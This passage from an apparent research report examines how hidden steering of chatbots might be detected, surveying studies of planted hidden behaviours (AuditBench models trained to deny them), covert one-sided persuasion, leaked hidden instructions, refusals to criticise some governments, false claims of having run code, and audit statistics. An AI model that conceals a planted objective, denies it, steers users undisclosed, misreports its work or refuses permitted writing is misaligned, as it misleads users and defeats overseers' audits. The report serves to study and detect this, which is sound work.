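The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that someone could steer a conclusion by steering the choice of methods, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

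None of the study's four registered measures concerns sources or citations, so the results don't show whether the agent's bias affected the sources it offered. The design gives some reason to expect that citation recall would have missed this bias. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent that argued honestly for yield per hectare could have cited a sound source for every claim and still left out the case for measuring yield against costs.

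When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that it had an assigned position. A report by one of these analysts could cite respectable authorities for its methods without disclosing that an agent had proposed them, and checking the report's links would not reveal the omission.

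One-sided advice is also weak evidence of a hidden instruction. In a separate check, an agent with no instruction to favor any option chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An auditor who saw it repeatedly argue for the same method might wrongly suspect a hidden instruction.

The 86% figure comes from a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. People who ask a chatbot about batteries might be easier or harder to influence. More generally, the study found that a model can sway people by following a hidden instruction to take sides, without making a false claim.

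### How the leaks limit the evidence

These cases show that companies' chatbots have had hidden instructions about which people, laws and institutions they may mention or draw on, so it is not far-fetched to suspect one. They provide much less evidence about how such instructions affect citations, which nobody measured. Only the instruction in the February Grok case both concerned sources and had a documented effect on an answer, and the reports of that effect rest on a few screenshots and one reproduction by journalists.

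The public cases are also a poor sample of steering. WhatsApp's notes came out because of a bug, Grok's February order because users could read its reasoning or its prompt, and the May order because the replies made no sense. A well-written instruction that stayed on a company's server would not be among these cases, and neither would a preference taught through training, which leaves no text to leak. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common steering is.

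Which cases become known also depends on what journalists find newsworthy. Coverage of WhatsApp's 102 hidden blocks concentrated on the two that kept regulators and privacy law out of the conversation. A leaked order to speak warmly of a company's products would probably attract less attention than an order not to mention a regulator. Orders to withhold information may therefore be over-represented among the known cases, which would make omissions look like the usual result of steering.

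The book-recommendation experiment by Salvi and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the instruction themselves. Their instruction to promote certain books led the chatbot to make unsupported claims, which would lower citation recall. However, an instruction to withhold something can leave recall unchanged.

A citation audit of Grok that began after the news broke would have tested a chatbot without the hidden instruction. xAI reversed the February instruction soon after users reported it, and the May replies stopped within hours. The audit would have needed saved answers from the days before the news, but many of the relevant May replies were deleted.

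The reports do not describe anyone who, before the hidden instructions became public, had tried to detect them by counting these chatbots' citations, so the leaked cases do not show whether that method works.

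## Does steering a model in training change how it supports its claims?

Steering a model through training leaves no text that could leak, so the best evidence comes from models that researchers have steered themselves. These experiments show that training can make a model invent sources on a chosen topic, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model trained to favour one side, as in the battery example, would stop citing sources for that side.

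### How researchers plant a hidden behaviour

The largest public collection of such models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours are slants, such as self-promotion when summarizing information, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. Other versions invent references when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

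The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers observing the behaviour in a fictional model, PRISM-4, and then told the trained model in a short instruction that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when asked, so a second round of training taught them to deny the behaviour. This round used examples of good denials for all of the models and also penalized confessions for half of them.

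The training had side effects. Some models in the first batch finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message, in about 20% of the transcripts checked. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and retrained the models. They then compared three of the retrained models with the original and found that the retrained models sometimes invented facts they could not know, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4. This spot check did not measure how often that happened, but it suggests that steering a model on one subject can lead to unsupported claims on others, and those extra claims would not form a selective gap.

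### How often do auditors find it?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective that involved exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can do this test only once, because afterwards they know the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start each investigation without knowing the objective.

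Sheshadri and colleagues also used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies that had to start with set words | 51.6% |
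| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to a model's internals, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so a member of the public would be closer to the first row. Success also depended on the method of planting. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and examples of denials, and 22.2% for those that had learned from conversations and been penalized for confessing.

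Narrow slants were hard to find by chatting, because an auditor who never asks about the steered topic will see a normal model. One such slant, scepticism toward AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of that model, the investigator identified the slant in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with either of two batch tools. By contrast, chat alone was enough in 60 of 64 runs to identify models that withheld help when a user might harm animals.

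Every model in this test had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a benign one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

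Access to a model's internals can help reveal a planted objective when the objective is blatant. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, or to argue for one of two eccentric beliefs. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of a panel of reference models and isolated what was unusual. In all six paired runs, across two model families, the component that matched the planted objective ranked first.

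The results of an automated audit also depend on how the auditor sets it up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, a second responds to it and a third scores the response from 1 to 10. They tested for cheating on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Across the pairings, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. The target was the same throughout, so a difference in scores between two models means little unless the auditor had the same material for both.

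### A model trained to invent references

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for hidden behaviours by giving models a little more training. If a model already has a tendency, it should learn to show that tendency openly with less training than a model without it. To run the test, an auditor takes several steps:

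1. Write a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, but allow only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change.
3. Score how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable weights free to change, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same with a model, or a behaviour, that should have no hidden tendency.

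Suppose full fine-tuning brings the score to 50 and limited fine-tuning brings it to 32. The ratio is 0.64, so limited fine-tuning recovered about two-thirds of the behaviour. If *p* is too small, the model learns nothing, and if *p* is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped mentioning obvious dangers. Ten attempts to make these models reveal their behaviour failed to distinguish them from normal controls, but limited fine-tuning succeeded.

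The researchers then studied AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, including the one that invents references. They scored its "hallucinated citations" in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The first scoring was used to select the AuditBench models whose behaviour was clear enough to include. The citation model answered prompts such as a request for the exact citation of a 2019 paper on "mesa-optimization" by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a paper that seems not to exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer from 0, for real citations or an honest correction, to 100, for confident fabrication. The citation model met both requirements for inclusion. It showed its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen3-14B was above 20 percentage points.

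This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a citation gap on a chosen topic, because the fine-tuned model can be compared with the original. But the researchers trained the model to invent citations. The battery example would require evidence that a model trained to favour a side invents citations as a result. The grader also relied on its own knowledge of the literature instead of looking the papers up, so it could mistake an obscure real paper for an invented one.

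The prompts would be less useful for showing that the gap is selective. A matching prompt about photography asks for a landmark paper on removing noise from images, and such papers exist. Even an unsteered model might invent more references for the Yudkowsky prompt, because that prompt assumes a paper that nobody can find.

The second scoring was part of the limited fine-tuning itself and measured a related behaviour that neither model showed often at the start. Each prompt gave the title, year and sole author of a real paper and asked for a one-sentence introduction. The answers in the training examples added a false co-author, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. A response counted only if it confidently added someone who did not write the paper.

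After 200 such examples, the citation model added wrong authors more often than Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. Training the model to invent references had apparently made it more likely to corrupt real ones. Neither scoring method checked whether a source supported a claim, so neither measured citation recall.

Seven AuditBench models passed the screening, and the test distinguished all of them from Qwen3-14B. Six others failed the screening, including the one with a loyalty to Russia and the one with a bias toward self-promotion. The evidence is therefore thinnest for subtle favouritism, the kind of steering that the battery example suggests.

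Limited fine-tuning also can't show that anyone planted a tendency. Kane and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The result looks like the one for a planted behaviour, although nobody is known to have trained the model to make these false claims. Investigators using the method must also be able to fine-tune the model and guess what to look for, and the researchers did not establish its false positive or false negative rates.

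### Advice that leans without disclosing it

Ordinary models can also push users toward one side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far people should defer to AI. They first made each model choose between two opposing answers and treated its choice as its own position. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question as a hypothetical, or advise a user who faced the decision. In the last two cases, the user said which way they were leaning.

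Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4. Positive scores favoured the model's own side, and negative scores favoured the other. If *a* is the score when the user leans toward the model's side and *b* is the score when the user leans the other way, then

own influence = (a + b) / 2

user influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and a user influence of 4. A model that always argues for its own side scores +4 both times, which gives an own influence of 4 and a user influence of 0. Scores of +3 and +1 would give an own influence of 2 and a user influence of 1.

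All six models argued for a side almost perfectly when asked to, with an average user influence of 3.87 and an own influence near zero. They differed when a user wanted help with a decision. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Their neutrality had different explanations, since Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions when forced to choose, and Sonnet on only 4%.

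In the hypothetical conversations, models made a one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16% when it matched. The gap for one-sided praise of the opposing view was wider, at 36% against 4%. Few of the critical replies disclosed that the model had a view:

| Model | Replies that criticized the user's position one-sidedly | Share of those that disclosed a view |
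|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| All six | 31% | 15% |

The models did not disclose a view in 85% of the critical replies, but that figure somewhat overstates how much they concealed. A reply counted as disclosure only if two AI classifiers agreed that it stated a view as the model's own. Grok reached a verdict in nearly every reply but almost never called it an opinion, and a user can tell from a plain verdict which side Grok is on.

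Pradhan and colleagues also applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, to the three open models. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost completely, yet a probe identified the side Ministral itself would choose with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Pushing the activations away from that side reversed the advice in two of the three models. A model can therefore have a preference that is measurable in its activations but doesn't show in its answers.

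The researchers conclude that training determines how strongly a model's answers favor one side, since every model can argue for either side on request. They leave open whether any developer intended this result. They did not examine sources. Citation recall would not detect one-sided criticism that is accurate and well cited.

### Reluctance to criticize restrictive governments

In July 2026, the Associated Press reported on a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to the report, carried by ABC News as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a critical pamphlet about Donald Trump or King Charles III but not about the rulers of China, Thailand or Saudi Arabia.

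For its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten models in March 2026 about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board repeated each question five times and collected 13,524 responses.

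Models refused to write a critical protest flyer or limerick 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The study's text and one of its tables give different rates for several Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, so comparisons involving those models are less reliable.

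A hidden instruction in a chat product cannot explain the difference, because the Board used the models through developer interfaces and supplied its own neutral instruction. It also switched off the optional content filters. The difference more likely comes from the models' training, but the Board could not determine whether anyone intended it.

Developers may have told their models to protect certain rulers. Some refusals seem to support this. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the king, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it could not criticize any political leader. But Claude wrote the flyers about Trump and Charles III in all five attempts, so it was not applying a general rule. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

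The DeepSeek models provide the most suggestive evidence of deliberate steering. All 60 answers in which DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion about Chinese leaders or institutions were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey. As a Chinese company subject to Chinese law, DeepSeek has an obvious reason to train its models this way, but a model trained on a lot of text from China might give similar answers without deliberate steering.

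### What censored text can do by itself

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that second explanation in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, but the share was as high as 24% among those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a model's citation to the page where such a passage appeared would often not show that the state had scripted or selected it.

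The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an older open model, more training on Chinese text. After it trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Comparing the same model before and after training shows that the text alone can slant a model.

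Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese version more favourable 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Waight and colleagues believe this influence on AI has so far been indirect and unintentional, and ABC News reports that they found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots.

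Censored training text is a weaker explanation for the refusals the Oversight Board recorded. The Board asked its questions in English, and the slant Waight and colleagues found was strongest in Chinese. A model trained on text that praises the state should also recommend supporting restrictive governments, but the models the Board tested were more likely to recommend supporting permissive ones.

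A third explanation is that developers trained their models to avoid putting people in danger, and the models associate protest against restrictive governments with danger. Models were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones, and 57% of those answers about restrictive governments mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive ones. This explanation fits the American models fairly well. If it is right, developers steered the models toward caution, and shielding certain rulers was a side effect.

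Taiwan doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. It is a democracy with strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model treats anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

None of this appears in citation recall, because a refusal contains no claims and so has no recall to measure. The difference would appear only in coverage or in a count of how often the model answers.

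### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares citation recall before and after researchers deliberately steer a model on a topic. Such an experiment would start with a model that normally cites its sources, train a copy to favour company B, and ask both versions the same questions about companies A and B using the same documents. The effect of the steering would be

effect = (change in recall for company B) − (change in recall for company A)

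With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Recall before | Recall after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about company A | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Claims about company B | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

The effect is −15 points. Subtracting company A's change keeps any general damage from fine-tuning, such as the invented facts in the AuditBench models, out of this estimate.

If the training examples praise company B without links, the model may learn to leave out links whenever it writes about company B. Training a second copy of the model on neutral statements about company B, also without links, would show how much of any drop in links comes from imitating the format. Repeating the training several times would show how much the result varies by chance.

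The documents should also vary, with one version supporting the praise of company B and another not supporting it. If steering lowers citation recall because the model makes claims that no source backs, the drop should be much larger in the second version. In the first, citation recall might not change even if the model mentions fewer of company B's product recalls, so the experiment should measure coverage too.

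Existing results don't show whether steering a model in training would raise or lower its citation recall. The hidden instruction in the book experiment increased unverifiable praise, but fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made claims slightly more accurate. Training that rewards good citations can also raise recall, so a developer who wanted a biased model that cites its claims well could presumably train for both.

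Researchers could run a first version of this test now, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data. The models that promote themselves or oppose AI regulation would be good candidates. Researchers would need to give them and the original Llama the same documents, ask for citations, and check the claims on the steered topic and an unrelated one.

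## How could an auditor test for a selective gap, and how often would the alarm be false?

Researchers who steer a model themselves can compare it with the original, but someone auditing a commercial assistant has no unsteered copy. The auditor usually sees only the questions and answers, so the test is a black-box audit. For comparison, the auditor has to ask the same questions about other companies and put all of them to another model as well.

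### Writing the plan first

Suppose an auditor suspects an assistant of favouring company B. Before asking it anything, the auditor should write down:

1. The outcome to measure, which here is the share of claims that are unsupported (100% minus citation recall).
2. The questions about company B, and matching questions about comparable companies.
3. The documents that the assistant will receive with each question.
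4. How often to repeat each question.
5. The judge's rule for what counts as support, and what to hide from the judge.
6. A reference model, which is a comparison model believed to lack the suspected steering. It will answer the same questions.
7. How many topics to test, and how large a gap will count as a finding.

An auditor could count many things in an answer, including missing links, dead links, weak sources and omitted product recalls. If the auditor counts them all and reports whichever differs most between the companies, chance alone will often produce a gap. The plan should measure coverage separately, because a model steered to omit facts can still have perfect citation recall.

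An auditor should exclude the answers that first raised the suspicion, because a result picked for looking extreme tends to look less extreme when measured again. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan then concentrated on the two that shifted most clearly. One was how often a model turned down chances to gain resources or influence for itself. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered that rate by about 18 points in the preliminary run, but by 12 points on newly written questions.

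### Matching the questions and the documents

The easiest way to match two questions is to make them identical except for a name. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with about 1.9 billion data points from sixteen models. Each text contained everything needed to classify it, so if swapping the name changed a model's classification, the name was responsible. Anthropic tests Claude for political bias with a related method, Paired Prompts, which compares Claude's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives.

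The available evidence about two companies can differ even when the auditor words the questions identically. Company B may be older, or more of its press coverage may be behind paywalls, and these differences can produce a gap without any steering. The auditor can remove many of them by supplying the documents instead of letting the assistant search. Each company's file might contain one regulator's notice, two product reviews and a press release, with the same number of favourable and unfavourable facts.

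A stricter version uses one file for both companies and swaps the names in it, so any difference in citations can't come from the evidence. The documents' labels should also match, because labels can affect which documents a model cites. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave models the same documents but changed whether each was labelled as written by a person or a language model. When the document containing the answer had the "human" label and the others had the "LLM" label, Llama 3 8B cited it for 78% of questions. When the researchers reversed the labels, the figure was 70%. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes two ways to test for such effects. One is to hide web addresses and source names and then restore them, and the other is to swap them between sources a model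 prefers and sources it avoids.

This control makes the test less realistic. A model's training data may contradict the file, for instance if company B never recalled the product described there, and the conflict could affect how the model cites. Supplying the documents also bypasses the assistant's own search, so the test would miss steering that works by filtering search results. A second round with the live assistant would cover that possibility, though its results would be harder to interpret.

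### Running the test and judging the answers

Repeating each question helps because answers vary from run to run. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 responses about alternative uses for plastic bottles. Differences between runs of the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variation.

Repeating each question helps only up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the auditor chose. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly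 a model picks its words, to make answers more uniform, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can bias the result.

Other settings can hide steering completely. Kaplan fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned down self-serving options about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often. The experiment did not involve citations, but it suggests that an auditor should test an assistant in both modes if the product offers them.

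The judge needs an exact rule for what counts as support but should not know which company is under suspicion or which model wrote the answer. Replacing the companies' names with "company X" in both the answers and the documents would hide most of this, though a famous product recall might still identify a company. People who check the judge by labeling a sample of claims should not see the judge's labels.

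Studies disagree about how much noise the judge adds, largely because they measure different things. When Kaplan had the same judge score 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three judges on a safety benchmark and attributed 44% of the variance to the choice of judge. A judge can give the same label every time and still be too lenient toward one company, and scoring more answers with it won't remove that error.

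In Messing's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they have different weaknesses.

The auditor should also test the whole procedure on cases where the answer is known. Kaplan took two samples from each of 40 model versions and settings, so the true difference within each pair was zero. On the self-interest questions, the measured difference was significant in 2 of the 40 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. In a citation audit, the auditor could treat each comparison company as the suspect in turn. If several of them have gaps as large as company B's, company B's gap is not unusual.

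The auditor can also check whether the test misses bias by giving another model a hidden instruction to favour company B. If the test doesn't detect that bias, a clean result for the commercial assistant is little evidence that it is unbiased.

### A worked example

In this invented audit, the assistant answers 50 questions about company B and 50 matching questions about similar companies. Each answer contains eight claims, so there are 400 claims in each group. The judge finds 120 of the claims about company B unsupported (30%), compared with 72 of the claims about the other companies (18%), a gap of 12 percentage points.

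The simplest standard error treats every claim as independent:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.030, or 3.0 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 6 to 18 points, which looks decisive.

But claims in the same answer are not independent. An answer that omits one link often omits several, perhaps because the model relied on memory throughout. Suppose the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. With *m* claims per answer and a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

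√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = √(1 + 7 × 0.2) = 1.55

This raises the standard error to 4.6 points and widens the interval to between 3 and 21 points. The 400 claims in each group carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. Miller found a larger adjustment on one reading test, where many questions share a passage and the correct standard error was three times the naive one. If the auditor repeats questions, all claims from all answers to the same question belong in one cluster.

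The reference model then answers the same 100 questions. Its unsupported claims make up 27% for company B and 18% for the other companies, a gap of 9 points. Subtracting this from the assistant's gap leaves 3 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 4.6, so the difference between them has a standard error of

√(4.6² + 4.6²) = 6.5 points

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
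| Assistant, treating claims as independent | 12 points | 3.0 | 6 to 18 |
| Assistant, allowing for claims in the same answer | 12 points | 4.6 | 3 to 21 |
| Assistant minus reference model | 3 points | 6.5 | −10 to 16 |

The last row is inconclusive because the assistant could have an extra gap of 15 points or none at all. By a standard rule that Kaplan also uses, a test will detect a true difference 80% of the time if the difference is 2.8 standard errors. In this audit, 2.8 standard errors is 18 points, which is more than the entire gap that prompted the suspicion. Detecting a difference of 6 points as reliably would take about nine times as many answers.

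The auditor can get a somewhat more precise estimate from the same data by comparing the two models question by question. If a question about battery fires is hard to source for one model, it is probably hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty. Under Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results would reduce the standard error of the difference from 6.5 to 4.6 points and narrow the interval to between −6 and 12, which still includes zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to more than two models, which would help an auditor with several reference models.

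### Choosing a reference model

The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the reference model. If its developer also favours company B, or trained it on the suspect assistant's answers, both models will have the same gap and the subtraction will hide the steering. If the reference model is merely better at reading company B's documents, the subtraction will leave a gap that looks like steering.

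Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put the same questions to eight models and chatbots and measured how far each one's answers differed from the others'. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 stood out when they used DeepSeek's own service, but not when they used a copy on Amazon's servers. On 100 questions about sensitive American issues, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable and neither stood out. The American questions served the same purpose as the matched companies in the battery audit, and the Amazon copy was about as close to an ideal reference model as an outsider could get.

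They also tested Meta's chatbot with 50 questions about Meta. The chatbot differed clearly from the other models, but the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not. DeepSeek-R1 also stood out on the questions about censorship by Meta, a topic in which DeepSeek has no obvious stake. An auditor testing DeepSeek on that topic might have mistaken this result for a deliberate policy.

Most of the models in the comparison came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different selection could change the results. They recommend treating each model in turn as the suspect, to check whether any of the reference models is itself unusual. Their scores measure differences in content, framing and evasiveness, not missing citations, but a citation audit would depend on its reference models in the same way.

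### Testing many topics

An organization that monitors chatbots would probably test many companies, which is another source of false alarms. If it tests 40 companies that nobody favours and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, it should expect two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 companies, the threshold becomes 0.00125. The 12-point gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.01, so it counts as a finding if the auditor named company B in advance, but not if the auditor picked company B because it had the largest gap of the 40. The naive standard error, which ignores the clustering of claims, would have given a p-value of about 0.00006. That is below the corrected threshold, so an auditor who ignores clustering could still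 raise a false alarm after applying the correction.

The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods are less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold slightly for each larger p-value in turn. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first screening that someone will follow up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison it runs, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

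*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases in hiring, lending and university admissions. The software generated pairs of applications that differed in one detail, then compared how often the decision flipped in each direction. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The p-value was below one in a million, so the finding survived a Bonferroni correction. An audit with 50 questions per topic would be too small to detect a difference of that size.

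Checking the results after every batch and stopping at the first significant one is another way of running many tests, which makes false findings more likely. To avoid this, Arcuschin and colleagues set very strict thresholds for the early checks and relaxed them as data accumulated. This cut the number of queries by about a third without raising the rate of false findings.

### Can a judge recognize steering in a single answer?

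A matched test takes hundreds of answers, so it would be convenient if a judge could read one answer and tell whether someone had steered it. Srivastav and colleagues tested this in their study of hidden intentions. They defined ten categories:

- strategic vagueness
- false claims of authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe computer code
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
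- telling users what they want to hear
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

The answers with known labels came from two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were instructed to misbehave on certain subjects and behave normally otherwise. For commercial manipulation, the model promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars, or Lenovo whenever it was about laptops. Each category had 400 prompts, for a total of 4,000, and about half of the answers contained the planted behaviour.

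Language models then judged each answer under two conditions. In one, the judge had a description of the specific manipulation to look for. In the other, it had only a general instruction to look for manipulation. These are the average error rates for six of the judges:

| Judge | False alarms, told | Missed, told | False alarms, not told | Missed, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
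| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 3% | 90% | 1% |

Without a description of what to look for, some judges missed about half of the manipulation and others flagged most of the innocent answers. Strategic vagueness was the hardest category to recognize. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of the vague answers with that description and 96% without it.

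Judges that reason before answering had no consistent advantage. In the condition without a description, the newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more. Models released since then may do better.

Srivastav and colleagues also gave the judge all ten descriptions at once. GPT-4.1 then missed only 9% of the manipulation, but its false alarm rate rose to 29%. A longer list gives a judge more reasons to flag an innocent answer.

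An auditor can give the judge a specific description, and get the advantage of doing so, while still hiding the suspicion. In the battery audit, the auditor can tell the judge exactly what an unsupported claim is without revealing that company B is the suspect.

### From error rates to false alarms

When it had a description, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of the manipulation and raised false alarms on 10% of the innocent answers. About nine in ten of its alarms were correct, but only because half of the answers in the test contained manipulation.

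The share of alarms that are correct is the judge's precision, which is a different quantity from citation precision. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common steering is among the cases examined, before looking at the evidence. Write π for the base rate, *d* for the share of steered answers that the judge detects and *f* for the share of innocent answers that it flags. The correct alarms make up *d*π of all answers, and the false ones make up *f*(1 − π). Bayes' rule then gives

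precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

If half of the answers are steered, the judge's precision is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.05), or about 90%. If only 1% are steered, 10,000 answers include 100 steered ones, and the judge flags 88 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 unsteered answers, so only 88 of its 1,078 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%.

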